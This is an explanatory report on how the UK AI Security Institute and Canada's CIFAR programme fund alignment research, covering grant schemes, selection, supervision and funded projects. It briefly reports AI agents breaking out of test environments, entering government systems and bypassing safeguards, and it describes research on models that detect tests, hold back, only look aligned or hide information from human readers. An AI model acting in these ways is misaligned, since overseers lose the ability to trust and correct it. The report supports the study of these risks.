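# Funding outside alignment research or doing it in-house at government AI institutes

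## Two ways for a government institute to get alignment research done

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. AI companies, universities and nonprofits do most of it. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to study the safety or security of advanced AI, and some of these institutes also want alignment research done. They can hire researchers or pay researchers who work elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has done both. Canada runs a research programme through CIFAR, an independent research organisation.

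### Why an institute might want more than tests

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023, in the run-up to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

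Its best-known work is testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) opens with a reporter's visit in May 2026, when four of the institute's experts were tricking a chatbot into giving out instructions for making anthrax. A government can learn from tests like this what a model can do and how easily its safeguards can be bypassed. The tests don't fix the misbehavior they reveal, so somebody else has to work out how to train the next model not to misbehave.

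This kind of misbehaviour has already happened. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, described incidents over the summer that OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had reported. In each one, people gave a task to an AI agent (a model that can use software tools and act over many steps), usually with some rules or a description of its surroundings, and left it alone for hours or days. The agents then did things that nobody had anticipated. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) inquiry listed agents that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. Such failures can happen without anyone intending harm, because an agent given a legitimate task may also do things its operators didn't ask for.

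The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes alignment research from safeguards and control research in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. Safeguards research tries to stop people misusing a model. Control research uses monitors and human auditors to limit the damage a model can do if it is working against its operators. The institute doesn't stop at control because, on its current understanding, control methods don't reliably scale, since auditing becomes too hard for humans past some level of capability. Operators then need a model that is actually trying to do what they intended.

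Alignment depends on solving problems that are still open. One is scalable oversight, or how to reward good behaviour in training when people can no longer judge the work efficiently. For example, a trainer who can't tell a sound program from a subtly broken one will reward both. Another is ensuring that the errors left after training aren't arranged in a way that would subvert what people wanted. A third is getting the AI assistants that researchers hope to use to supervise other AIs to perform at their best, since an assistant that holds back is a poor supervisor.

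In late November 2026, UK AISI wrote to the Prime Minister to argue for more research. Its staff wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were "highly uncertain" about their main worry, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. An institute that does safety research has an interest in saying that more is needed, but two companies that build the models reported incidents of their own that summer, which also support the case for more research.

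UK AISI may also have a more political reason to fund alignment research, because it is not a regulator. It sees models before release because companies let it, and the MPs on the committee noted that nothing obliges a company to act when its own safety assessment differs from the institute's. A body that can't order a fix may do better by developing one that companies would want to adopt. This is an inference, not official policy, but it would explain why a testing organisation has a research fund.

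### From the payroll to a cheque for somebody else

An institute can fund alignment research in at least four ways, which differ mainly in how much control it keeps after it has paid out the money.

A government institute can employ researchers and direct them itself, which is in-house research. It can sign a contract with a supplier to deliver what it specifies. It can make a grant to pay for a project that outside researchers propose. The funding agreement commits them to doing the project, not to finding a particular answer. The institute can also delegate the choice of projects to an independent body funded by the state.

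| Arrangement | Who chooses the question | Who does the work | Who owns the result | Who keeps the know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed staff | The institute | Its own researchers | The state | The institute, while those researchers stay |
| Contract | The institute, in a specification | An outside supplier | Whoever the contract names | Mostly the supplier |
| Closely supervised grant | The applicant, within the institute's themes and with its advice | The applicant's team | Usually the researchers or their employer | The team, with a share for the supervising staff |
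| Delegated funding | The independent body and the researchers it picks | Those researchers | Usually the researchers or their employer | The researchers and, to some extent, the body |

These are typical cases, and a particular agreement can depart from any of them. The ownership column probably matters less than it looks. Copyright in what British civil servants write on the job belongs to the Crown, whereas a university normally keeps the rights to work done under a grant. But the usual product of alignment research is a paper or a piece of open-source code, which anyone can read or run, so a government rarely needs to own it. (Commercial work is different, and ownership would count for more there.)

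A published paper leaves out most of the know-how its authors gained, including which ideas failed, which results looked good but weren't, and what they would try next. That knowledge stays with the researchers, so an institute loses it when they leave, as UK AISI found in 2026 when senior alignment staff left to found a nonprofit.

Contracts suit alignment research less well than other kinds of funding do, because they work best when a buyer can describe the work in advance, such as building a simulated company network in which to test agents. Nobody can specify the solution to scalable oversight, because nobody knows what it looks like. A buyer could instead contract for a year of somebody's work on the problem, but that would be close to a grant.

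The boundary is also blurry for research that the institute funds. UK AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in 2025, awards grants, yet the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder (2025), lists it among the tenders, with "Other: GRANT" as the procedure type. The fund's conditions also resemble a contract's. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, the institute pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones. Grantees also report against financial and non-financial performance measures and attend regular progress meetings. Before awarding a grant, UK AISI has a staff member, called a Research Sponsor, work with each shortlisted applicant on the full proposal. The resulting project is therefore partly the institute's idea, although the application form names only the researcher.

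Delegation can also be partial. For its first grant scheme, UK AISI set the theme and ran the programme, but the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK led the evaluation of applications. Both belong to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research.

### UK AISI's grants and its own teams

That first scheme was the Systemic Safety Grants. The government announced it as an £8.5 million programme at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and opened it to applicants that October. The initial funding was £4 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Each award was a seed grant of up to £200,000, with a term of 12 months according to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* notice. The plan was to invite bids for larger projects later. Over 300 universities, businesses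 and nonprofits applied, and AI Security Institute staff announced 20 winners, fewer than one in fifteen. Twenty grants at the maximum would total the initial £4 million.

None of this was aimed at alignment. "Systemic" safety means protecting the systems that use AI, such as financial markets, hospitals and energy grids, whatever the model itself is like. The scheme gave the institute useful practice in running a competition, but alignment researchers would have had to stretch their proposals to fit the call.

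The Challenge Fund followed on 5 March 2025. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* put it at £5 million, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits in the UK and abroad. This time alignment was one of the four subjects, alongside safeguards, control and societal resilience. The process was quick by the standards of public research funding. Under the published timetable, applicants would wait about ten weeks at most between a first expression of interest and a decision. But the sums were small. Five million pounds pays for 25 projects at the maximum grant or 100 at the minimum, spread over four subjects, and £200,000 covers perhaps two postdoctoral researchers for a year once a university has added its overheads.

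On 30 July 2025, two days before the Challenge Fund closed, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a larger fund for alignment alone. The UK government's launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promised over £15 million, grants of up to £1 million (five times the old ceiling), up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and private venture capital for companies working on alignment. Canada's institute, Anthropic, CIFAR and several philanthropic funders joined as partners. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million. Its first round awarded more than that to over 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. UK AISI kept the Research Sponsor from the Challenge Fund in the selection process.

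| Scheme | Opened | Money announced | Largest standard grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | £4m at first, £8.5m planned | £200,000 | Protecting society and infrastructure |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5m | £200,000 | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £15m, later over £27m | £1m | Alignment |

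The institute was also hiring over the same period. In the spring of 2025 it advertised for research scientists and engineers in three teams, Safeguards Analysis, Control and Alignment, and said it would scale up its work to "conduct and fund" research on reducing the risks. Its plans for control and alignment differed. For control, UK AISI described its own focus on realistic test environments, stronger simulated attackers and better protocols. For alignment, it wrote of breaking the field into well-defined problems and steering money and effort towards them, to draw on academia and industry, and it listed research it was excited about funding. So from early on, a good part of the alignment team's job was to work out what other people should study.

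The AI Security Institute had just over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the department's last annual report, published in July 2026 (DSIT, 2026). The most recent official figure for its yearly budget is £66 million, from the institute's *About* page, which dates from before the move out of DSIT. The Spending Review of June 2025 had set aside £240 million for the institute (Civil Service World, *Spending Review* coverage). In October 2026 the Chancellor added £120 million without giving a number of years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, that would add £40 million a year, so £66 million is probably now an underestimate.

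The grants are modest compared with those budgets. The initial Systemic Safety pot, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project total about £36 million. If UK AISI had provided all of that money and paid it out within two years, the grants would have taken up a little over a quarter of its budget for those years, at £66 million a year. Other funders contributed to the Alignment Project, so the true share is lower, and the institute has spent most of its money in-house.

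For alignment alone, however, UK AISI may well have arranged for more research outside the institute than inside it, even though it has one of the stronger in-house teams in any government. Alignment is one of seven example research areas on the institute's own list, which also includes cyber misuse and AI's influence on people's opinions. An equal seventh of £66 million would be about £9 million a year, though there is no particular reason to think the shares are equal. A single round of the Alignment Project committed £27 million.

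### What to compare

UK AISI funded outside alignment research and did its own at the same time, so the practical choice is how to divide money between the two, such as whether the next million pounds should go to staff salaries or outside projects. That choice depends on three comparisons.

The most basic difference between hiring researchers and giving grants is what the institute buys. A salary buys a person's working time for as long as they stay, while a grant buys a defined project, and often the use of a laboratory, students and expertise that the institute could never have hired. But the institute only gains from a grant if the project would not have happened anyway. Economists call this additionality, and the Challenge Fund made it a condition, asking for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The condition is hard to check, since every applicant has a reason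 to say yes. Hiring has the same problem, though it is less often noticed. A researcher who joins a government institute might otherwise have done similar work at an AI company.

The two approaches also differ in agenda control, the power to decide which questions people study and to change them as the work proceeds. A manager can quickly move an employee to a new problem. A grant-maker has most of its influence before it signs, through the themes it sets and the proposals it turns down, and much less afterwards. This is a disadvantage in a field where a new model can make a project look dated within months. But it also lets a team keep pursuing an idea its funder has stopped believing in, which is useful when the funder is wrong.

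Finally, the two approaches differ in who learns from the research. Management scholars use the term "absorptive capacity" for an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge, which depends on what its own people already know. Grants and staff are therefore not fully interchangeable, because an institute needs its own researchers to tell a promising proposal from one that is only well written, and to use the results. The Research Sponsor is one way to bring some of that learning into the institute. A staff member who follows a project for a year picks up part of what the team learns, though much less than the team itself.

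## How the UK Alignment Project selects and supervises research

Applications for the first round of the Alignment Project closed on 10 September 2025. UK AISI ran the competition in two stages. Applicants first sent in a short outline, and shortlisted teams then worked with a Research Sponsor on a full proposal, which a separate panel judged. The sponsor is the most unusual part of the design, because research funders more often leave applicants to write their proposals alone.

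### A case in 1,200 words

To lead a bid, a university lecturer needed an employment contract with the university that covered the whole project. PhD students could join a team but usually couldn't lead one, because most have no such contract. Independent researchers needed a host organisation to receive the money, and UK AISI expected to pair them with one. Companies could also apply, but they might get an investment in return for shares instead of a grant.

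UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the first submission to 1,200 words and a list of the team's five most relevant pieces of earlier work. Applicants, who could request as much as £1 million, had 500 words for a problem statement, in which they could explain what the problem was, why it mattered to the fund, how they would solve it and what was new about their approach. They had another 500 words for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget.

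Most applicants were rejected, so asking for short outlines saved a lot of effort. But 500 words is too few to show that a proof strategy will work or that an experiment rules out the obvious alternative explanations, so reviewers probably relied more on applicants' track records than they would have with full proposals.

UK AISI first checked that applicants were eligible and financially sound. The Research Sponsors then reviewed the outlines against five criteria.

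| Criterion | What the reviewers looked for | An invented proposal that would struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's research priorities | A study of bias in hiring software with no link to misaligned AI |
| Feasibility | Clear goals and methods, with a realistic timeline and budget | A general proof that any AI system is safe, due in six months |
| Innovation | A new approach that goes beyond small improvements | An existing benchmark translated into one more language |
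| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route to people who could use them | A theory with no plan for testing or applying it |
| Team | The skills, track record and resources to deliver | A plan to train very large models, from people who have never trained one |

A proposal had to pass all five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). This rule is hard on unusual ideas, because it is difficult to be both innovative and feasible. The less anybody has tried an approach, the harder it is to predict what it will produce and by when. UK AISI also told applicants at a webinar that it would evaluate outlines "holistically", so reviewers may have treated the criteria as minimum standards and then made an overall judgement.

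Applicants could meet the relevance criterion with research on either alignment or control, though the fund's name mentions only alignment. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* set two challenges: designing AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions (alignment), and stopping AI systems from carrying out such actions even when they attempt them (control).

UK AISI also said that it welcomed people who were only beginning to explore the field, by which it mainly meant established researchers from other disciplines. An economist with twenty years of work on auctions fitted this description better than a software engineer who wanted to start doing research. When somebody at the webinar asked about career changers without much research experience, UK AISI replied that approval was less likely without evidence of having delivered work in the field. It also refused to pay for training, saying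 that teams should already have the skills they needed.

UK AISI set a tight timetable for this stage, promising results by 17 or 18 September, about a week after the deadline. Some outlines will have come in earlier, since the form had been open for six weeks, but academics tend to submit at the last minute.

### Four weeks with a sponsor

If the lecturer made the shortlist, UK AISI assigned a sponsor based on the proposal's subject. The full application was due on 15 October, four weeks after the first-stage results, and UK AISI expected the joint work to take about three weeks. It had typically allowed two weeks for the smaller Challenge Fund.

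Sponsors advised on the research's scope, methods, risks and budget, and checked the application before submission. Suppose the lecturer had proposed that two AI models debate a question while a person judged which was right. A sponsor could point to an earlier failed attempt, ask what result would count against the method, or notice that the budget left out the cost of running the models. Staff also worked on each team's "theory of change", according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Here that means the steps by which a finding would make an AI system safer.

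This sort of help matters most to people from outside the field. A physicist may have a useful technique but not know which alignment problems it could apply to, or which of them others have already solved. But a panel reading the final proposal can't easily tell how much of the thinking came from the applicants, who will have much less help once the project starts.

A sponsor who has spent weeks improving a proposal will tend to want it to win. UK AISI called this "advocacy bias" and kept sponsors off the panel that assessed the full applications. Sponsors also weren't allowed to tell applicants the result. The panel made recommendations and a Selection Board made the decisions, although individual funders could also score proposals by their own criteria.

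### Most proposals failed at the outline stage

UK AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60.

| Stage | Proposals considered | Proposals that passed | Success rate | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Over 800 | 101 | Under 13% | Research Sponsors |
| Full application | 101 | 60 | 59% | Independent panel, then Selection Board |
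| Whole round | Over 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% | All of the above |

The overall success rate was close to that of the Systemic Safety Grants. Fewer than one in seven applicants reached the shortlist, and more than half of those received funding.

The sponsors had no vote on the full applications, but they had already reviewed the outlines, and about seven in eight proposals failed at that stage. This weakens the safeguard against sponsor bias, because the independent panel could turn down a project that a sponsor liked but could not rescue one that the sponsors had rejected in September. UK AISI said it took conflicts of interest into account from the first review onwards, which helps with personal ties but not with a reviewer who honestly thinks a whole line of research is a dead end.

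The winners came from 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The drop from 42 countries among applicants isn't good evidence of favouritism without a count of applications from each country. Sixty grants can cover only so many countries, and most people who work on alignment live in a few of them.

Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback. UK AISI told them they could revise their proposals and reapply in a later round, but the second round it had promised for the summer of 2026 did not open.

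### Planned for November, announced in February

UK AISI planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November 2025, at most 16 weeks after launching the fund. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, three months after the end of that period.

At least one team knew about its grant before the government announced the awards on 20 February. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, published news of its own grant on 10 February. Other teams may have known since November. The date suited the government because it was the last day of the AI Impact Summit in India, and ministers could announce the grants together with OpenAI and Microsoft as new backers.

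Some decisions may have come late, though, because some of the money did. The fund had about £15 million when it opened and £27 million by February. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its contribution did not influence the selection process and instead increased the number of "already-vetted" projects the fund could pay for in the current round. At the average grant of roughly £450,000, £15 million would have covered about 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist. On that rough estimate, more than 25 of the 60 projects could be funded only because more money arrived after the launch. The 59% success rate at the second stage therefore partly reflects how much money UK AISI had raised, not only how good the proposals were.

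### What the first round paid for

One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. Language models learn from text written by people, who lie, flatter and argue for their own interests, so a model that imitates the text can pick up the same habits. LawZero is building a component that tracks where each piece of web data came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can treat "this person claims X" differently from "X is true".

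Scientist AI also splits its reasoning between a part that proposes hypotheses and a part that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, so that it should assess claims without pursuing goals of its own. A checker with no goals would have no motive to deceive anyone. The difficult part is making sure that the readable exchange is the real reasoning, because two systems that train together could learn to pass information in wording that looks innocent to a human reader.

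LawZero's grant also raises a question about the process, because Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. He may have had no part in the decision, since UK AISI's published rules leave decisions to the panel and the Selection Board. But UK AISI made LawZero the first of three examples in its announcement without explaining how it had handled the connection.

Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a very different project. They work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that produce the result the rule-maker wants when people have their own interests and private knowledge. An auction is the standard example. The two economists also work on information design, the study of what each participant should know. Both fields fit alignment well because a developer has to set rules for a system whose motives and knowledge are partly hidden.

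Part of their project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time and what trade-offs follow. Another part studies "memory design". Economists normally have to assume that people remember what has happened to them, but a developer can make an AI system forget. For example, an overseer could ask a model to explain the same decision twice and wipe its memory in between, so that the model couldn't keep a false story consistent by recalling its first answer. One risk is that the theory treats an AI system as a rational agent with stable preferences, which may be a poor description of a language model.

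Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the training process. Training software, called an optimiser, adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Many different settings of those numbers give similarly low error, and it is hard to predict which of them an ordinary optimiser will reach. This matters for safety if some settings produce aligned models and others produce models that only look aligned. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. An ordinary optimiser behaves roughly like a ball that rolls downhill and loses speed to friction until it stops in a valley. Their method keeps the ball's energy constant, so it keeps moving, and the time it spends in each region follows a known probability distribution. The project will test whether the method works at a meaningful scale and whether the added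 predictability makes it possible to steer training towards aligned models. The second test is the one that matters for alignment, because a method could be perfectly predictable and still give no way to tell which region is safe.

The ELLIS Institute's project is closer to UK AISI's own testing work. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping are studying test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will pass and then act differently in use, which would undermine much of a testing institute's work. The team plans to release benchmarks, methods for detecting test awareness inside a model, and techniques for reducing it.

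Other grants paid for theory. Ben Van Roy's project at Stanford will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Van Roy and Ramesh Johari are also members of a second funded project, led by John Duchi, on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

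### Why four to six months?

Research on questions like these usually takes years, but the original version of *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), dated 30 July, advised everyone to plan for four to six months, with longer projects allowed case by case. Two weeks later, UK AISI limited that advice to projects it funded directly and recommended six to 24 months for Alignment Project grants in general.

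UK AISI gave no reason for the difference, but annual budgets are the most likely explanation. British government departments are funded by financial year, which ends on 31 March, and can't freely carry unspent money into the next one. Under the published timetable, an applicant who heard back on 5 November and took the full two weeks to sign and two more to start would have begun on 3 December, with just under four months of the financial year left. Charities and companies don't have to spend by 31 March, which would explain why their projects could run for longer. According to *Alex HT's Shortform*, written around the time of the launch, the fund was looking to distribute its £15 million within six months, which would be consistent with wanting to commit the money before the financial year ended.

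The rest of the evidence fits less well. A six-month project starting in December would run into June, well past the end of the financial year. The Systemic Safety Grants had run for 12 months, so UK AISI was able to fund work across two financial years. DSIT, the department UK AISI belonged to at the time, gave the ELLIS Institute a grant for two years, four times the recommended maximum. When applicants at the webinar asked about start dates, UK AISI twice agreed that a project could start later, and both times it mentioned a future financial year.

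The advised length of four to six months may simply have come from the earlier Challenge Fund. Staff had evidently adapted that fund's text, because the July document contained a stray question about reusing old applications "for the Challenge Fund", which UK AISI corrected in August. Four to six months also suits a £50,000 grant better than a large one. At roughly £100,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, a team would need nine of them at once to spend £450,000 in six months, leaving aside computing costs. Annual budgets probably had some influence on the advice, but the evidence for this is circumstantial.

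### Paying and supervising a project

A successful applicant's university had two weeks to sign a funding agreement, and UK AISI expected the project to start about two weeks after that. The terms were usually not negotiable. UK AISI covered all eligible costs, including salaries and a share of overheads such as rent, but not lobbying or equipment that would mainly be useful after the project ended.

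The quick start made hiring difficult. At the webinar, one applicant pointed out that two weeks left no time to recruit anybody and that any delay would shorten the project. UK AISI answered that teams could build recruitment into their timelines, that it would try to accommodate a start as late as March 2026, and that it wouldn't reject a strong proposal for this reason alone. That is reasonable for a two-year project but doesn't help much with a six-month one, because a university often needs three months or more to advertise a post, interview candidates and wait for the new researcher to leave an old job. Short grants therefore favour groups that already have people free. Two of the three ELLIS leaders had joined their institute only in September and October 2025, while the competition was under way. A two-year grant gave them time to build a team, which a four-month grant would not have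 done.

As in the Challenge Fund, UK AISI paid monthly in arrears, against reports on milestones. The host of a £450,000 project lasting a year spends about £37,500 in the first month. If the report and the payment take another month, the host will have spent about £75,000 before any money arrives. A large university could easily cover that, but it could be most of the money a nonprofit with three employees has in the bank. UK AISI could make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional cases.

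Monthly payment in arrears was an improvement on the Challenge Fund's original terms, under which researchers were paid only when they finished. UK AISI switched to monthly payments about three months after launching the fund, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. It made the change after feedback from applicants, to ease the pressure on smaller organisations in particular. The Alignment Project kept monthly payments in arrears, even though its larger grants leave the host with higher costs to cover each month before it is reimbursed.

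Supervision after the award is fairly light. It typically consists of a monthly call with the Research Sponsor and reports against agreed financial and other measures, with more for larger projects. Sponsors may arrange extra meetings, but they don't have to visit the lab. A year of monthly calls comes to perhaps a dozen hours. That is enough to notice that a project is in trouble and offer some advice, but a manager inside the institute could spend that much time with a researcher in a week or two.

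If a team can't finish, it has to tell UK AISI, which then holds a formal review. Unless the team has valid reasons, the funders can stop paying or ask for part of the money back. An experiment that runs as planned and finds nothing is still a finished project, which may reassure researchers who worry about being punished for honest failure. A team that discovers in the third month that its question was the wrong one is in a harder position, because its monthly payments depend on reporting against milestones for work that is no longer worth doing.

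UK AISI's harshest rule is that the agreement ends if the lead applicant moves to another university, because the agreement is with the university and not the researcher. Many public research funders let a grant follow its lead researcher to a new employer. Under UK AISI's rule, the move could close the project and cut off the pay of everyone else working on it. The risk is small over six months and much larger over 24, especially for younger researchers on fixed-term contracts, who move most often. Leaving for an AI company would presumably end the grant too, since the lead applicant has to stay employed at the host organisation throughout. Companies recruit heavily in alignment, so this could happen quite often.

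At the end of a project, the team submits a final report on its findings and outputs, using UK AISI's template, and the Alignment Project's staff check whether it has delivered what it agreed to. Outputs can include papers, code, simulations, experiments and prototypes. Some results have already come out. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) is about efforts to instil good behaviour in a model during the stage between its general training on large amounts of text and its final tuning. It acknowledges a grant from the Alignment Project and another from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The fund allows shared funding as long as applicants declare it, but having several funders makes it harder to work out how much of a paper would have existed without UK AISI's money.

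## How Canada funds safety research through CIFAR

When Canada's government created the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, it gave C$27 million for research to CIFAR, a nonprofit that decides how to spend it. UK AISI's own researchers reviewed the outlines for the Alignment Project and helped applicants improve their proposals, but Canada's government left that kind of work to CIFAR. CIFAR began in 1982 as the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. It also supports research chairs at Canada's three national AI institutes: Mila in Montreal, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

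### The ministry, the National Research Council and CIFAR

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is an office in the federal industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. It coordinates policy and works with other countries' institutes, according to the ministry's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister to use in Parliament. The government set aside C$50 million over five years for the office, CIFAR and the National Research Council (NRC), the federal government's own research organisation. CIFAR has more than half, leaving C$23 million for the other two.

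The NRC carries out projects directed by the government. They deal with government priorities such as cybersecurity or involve other countries' institutes, as Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* reported. There are 13 of them, according to the ministry's note, on subjects that include deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents and benchmarks for testing models. NRC scientists work for the state, so this is the closest Canada comes to UK AISI's in-house research. But most of these subjects are not closely related to alignment, and the scientists work for the NRC rather than the institute.

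CIFAR's programme is "investigator-led", which means that researchers propose the projects.

| Decision | NRC projects | CIFAR's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | The government | The government |
| Subjects | The government | CIFAR, with outside advice |
| Individual projects | The government and the NRC | CIFAR |
| Who does the research | NRC scientists and partners | Mostly university researchers |

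### Who decides what CIFAR funds

CIFAR took its programme's first priorities from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, according to Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*. Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, led that report, which neither CIFAR nor the ministry wrote. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, lead the programme's scientific work as co-directors.

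An advisory council meets monthly by video call. CIFAR describes the council's job as giving "advice and guidance", so final approval of an award presumably rests with CIFAR's management. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists nine members besides the co-directors (CAISI here means Canada's institute). One member came from the NRC and none from the ministry.

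The ministry influences the programme mainly through a contribution agreement. In Canadian public finance, a contribution is money that the recipient must spend on an agreed purpose and account for afterwards. The ministry can therefore define the purpose, check the spending and decline to renew the funding. The ministry's *Evaluation of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) Canada funding to CIFAR* covered five years of earlier contributions, up to March 2021. The ministry probably can't tell CIFAR to fund a particular professor or drop a project that embarrasses the minister, but the agreement may give it some say over research subjects, and any organisation that depends on a ministry for money has reasons to listen to it.

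A more immediate worry about the programme's independence is that its advisers are close to the people it funds. Eight of the 11 co-directors and council members worked or held chairs at Mila, Amii or Vector, and all ten of the first projects included a researcher from one of the three. One grant went to a council member, Sheila McIlraith, and CIFAR announced it without explaining how the programme had handled the conflict of interest. Canada has spent years concentrating its AI researchers in these institutes, so the overlap isn't strong evidence of favouritism. When CIFAR later asked for projects led by social scientists and humanities scholars, only three of the eight winning teams included anyone from the three institutes.

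### What CIFAR has paid for

CIFAR opened its first call at the end of January 2025 and closed it four weeks later. *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported a plan to fund up to six projects, but CIFAR ended up funding ten. In June, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) reported that each of these Catalyst projects received C$100,000 for a year, which could support up to two postdoctoral researchers.

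The ten projects had little in common. Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto set out to make self-driving chemistry laboratories safer, with a recorder like an aircraft's black box and a simulated copy of the lab. Another team is building a tool to detect foreign disinformation campaigns. Gillian Hadfield's project, which is much closer to alignment, uses debates between AI agents to test and improve their reasoning about social norms. It starts from the view that people disagree about values and have built institutions to settle those disagreements. McIlraith's team wants to turn documents such as training manuals into formal rules for an AI agent, and people could read and check those rules.

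In November 2025, CIFAR added two larger teams, called Solution Networks, and gave each C$700,000 over two years. One is working on how to protect courts from AI-generated evidence. The other is working on AI models that serve speakers of some dialects worse than others, and Canada's International Development Research Centre is paying part of its costs (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*).

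CIFAR controlled the subject much more tightly this time, so researchers had little choice of question even though the programme was independent of government. It set two topics in advance, synthetic content and AI safety in the Global South. The version of the call that Memorial University circulated also excluded proposals that mainly aimed to advance a field of study or that offered only technical solutions. Those conditions would rule out most alignment research, which is technical and still lacks basic knowledge.

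CIFAR's next call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), was limited to applications led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities and offered up to C$70,000 a year for two years. In March 2026, CIFAR announced eight winners, who will share over C$1 million. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at the University of Toronto will compare how single and repeated conversations with a chatbot affect voters' opinions. A team led from the University of British Columbia is designing a way for Indigenous communities to govern AI, based partly on the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace. Economists and computer scientists at the same university are studying how to certify AI systems for particular professional roles (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

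### A million dollars for the Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, the day the Alignment Project opened, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced that the country's institute would contribute C$1 million to it through CIFAR. The Government of Canada (2025) valued the fund, then £15.9 million, at C$29 million. At that exchange rate, Canada's share was about £550,000, or 2% of the £27 million the fund eventually raised.

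The money went to four Canadian projects, each with C$165,000 for one year and a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each grant is about £90,000 a year, in a fund whose average grant was roughly £450,000. The first year costs C$660,000, which leaves C$340,000 of the C$1 million. That would pay for a second year for only two of the projects, so CIFAR will have to choose between them, cut the amounts or find another C$320,000.

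Two of the projects, both at the University of Alberta, are about what developers can conclude when a model seems to behave well. Bei Jiang is studying failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. If a model passes 10,000 tests without failing, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. A model with millions of users could still fail hundreds of times a day. Jiang plans to use statistical methods from other fields that deal with rare events. Linglong Kong is asking whether developers can rely on corrective training when a model starts to misbehave after release, or whether they need more basic safeguards.

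At the University of Toronto, Zhijing Jin is using game theory to look for provable limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together. The physicist Yonatan Kahn will train models on simulated particle-physics data. He knows exactly which hidden quantities produced the data, so he can check whether a model has learned them, which is rarely possible with internet text.

Canada's contribution could only go to Canadian research; *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) describes it as "specifically" for that purpose. The fund as a whole had no such rule, and Britain's science department paid for the ELLIS Institute's project in Germany. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit in Montreal, also won a grant, but it isn't one of CIFAR's four grantees, so another funder presumably paid.

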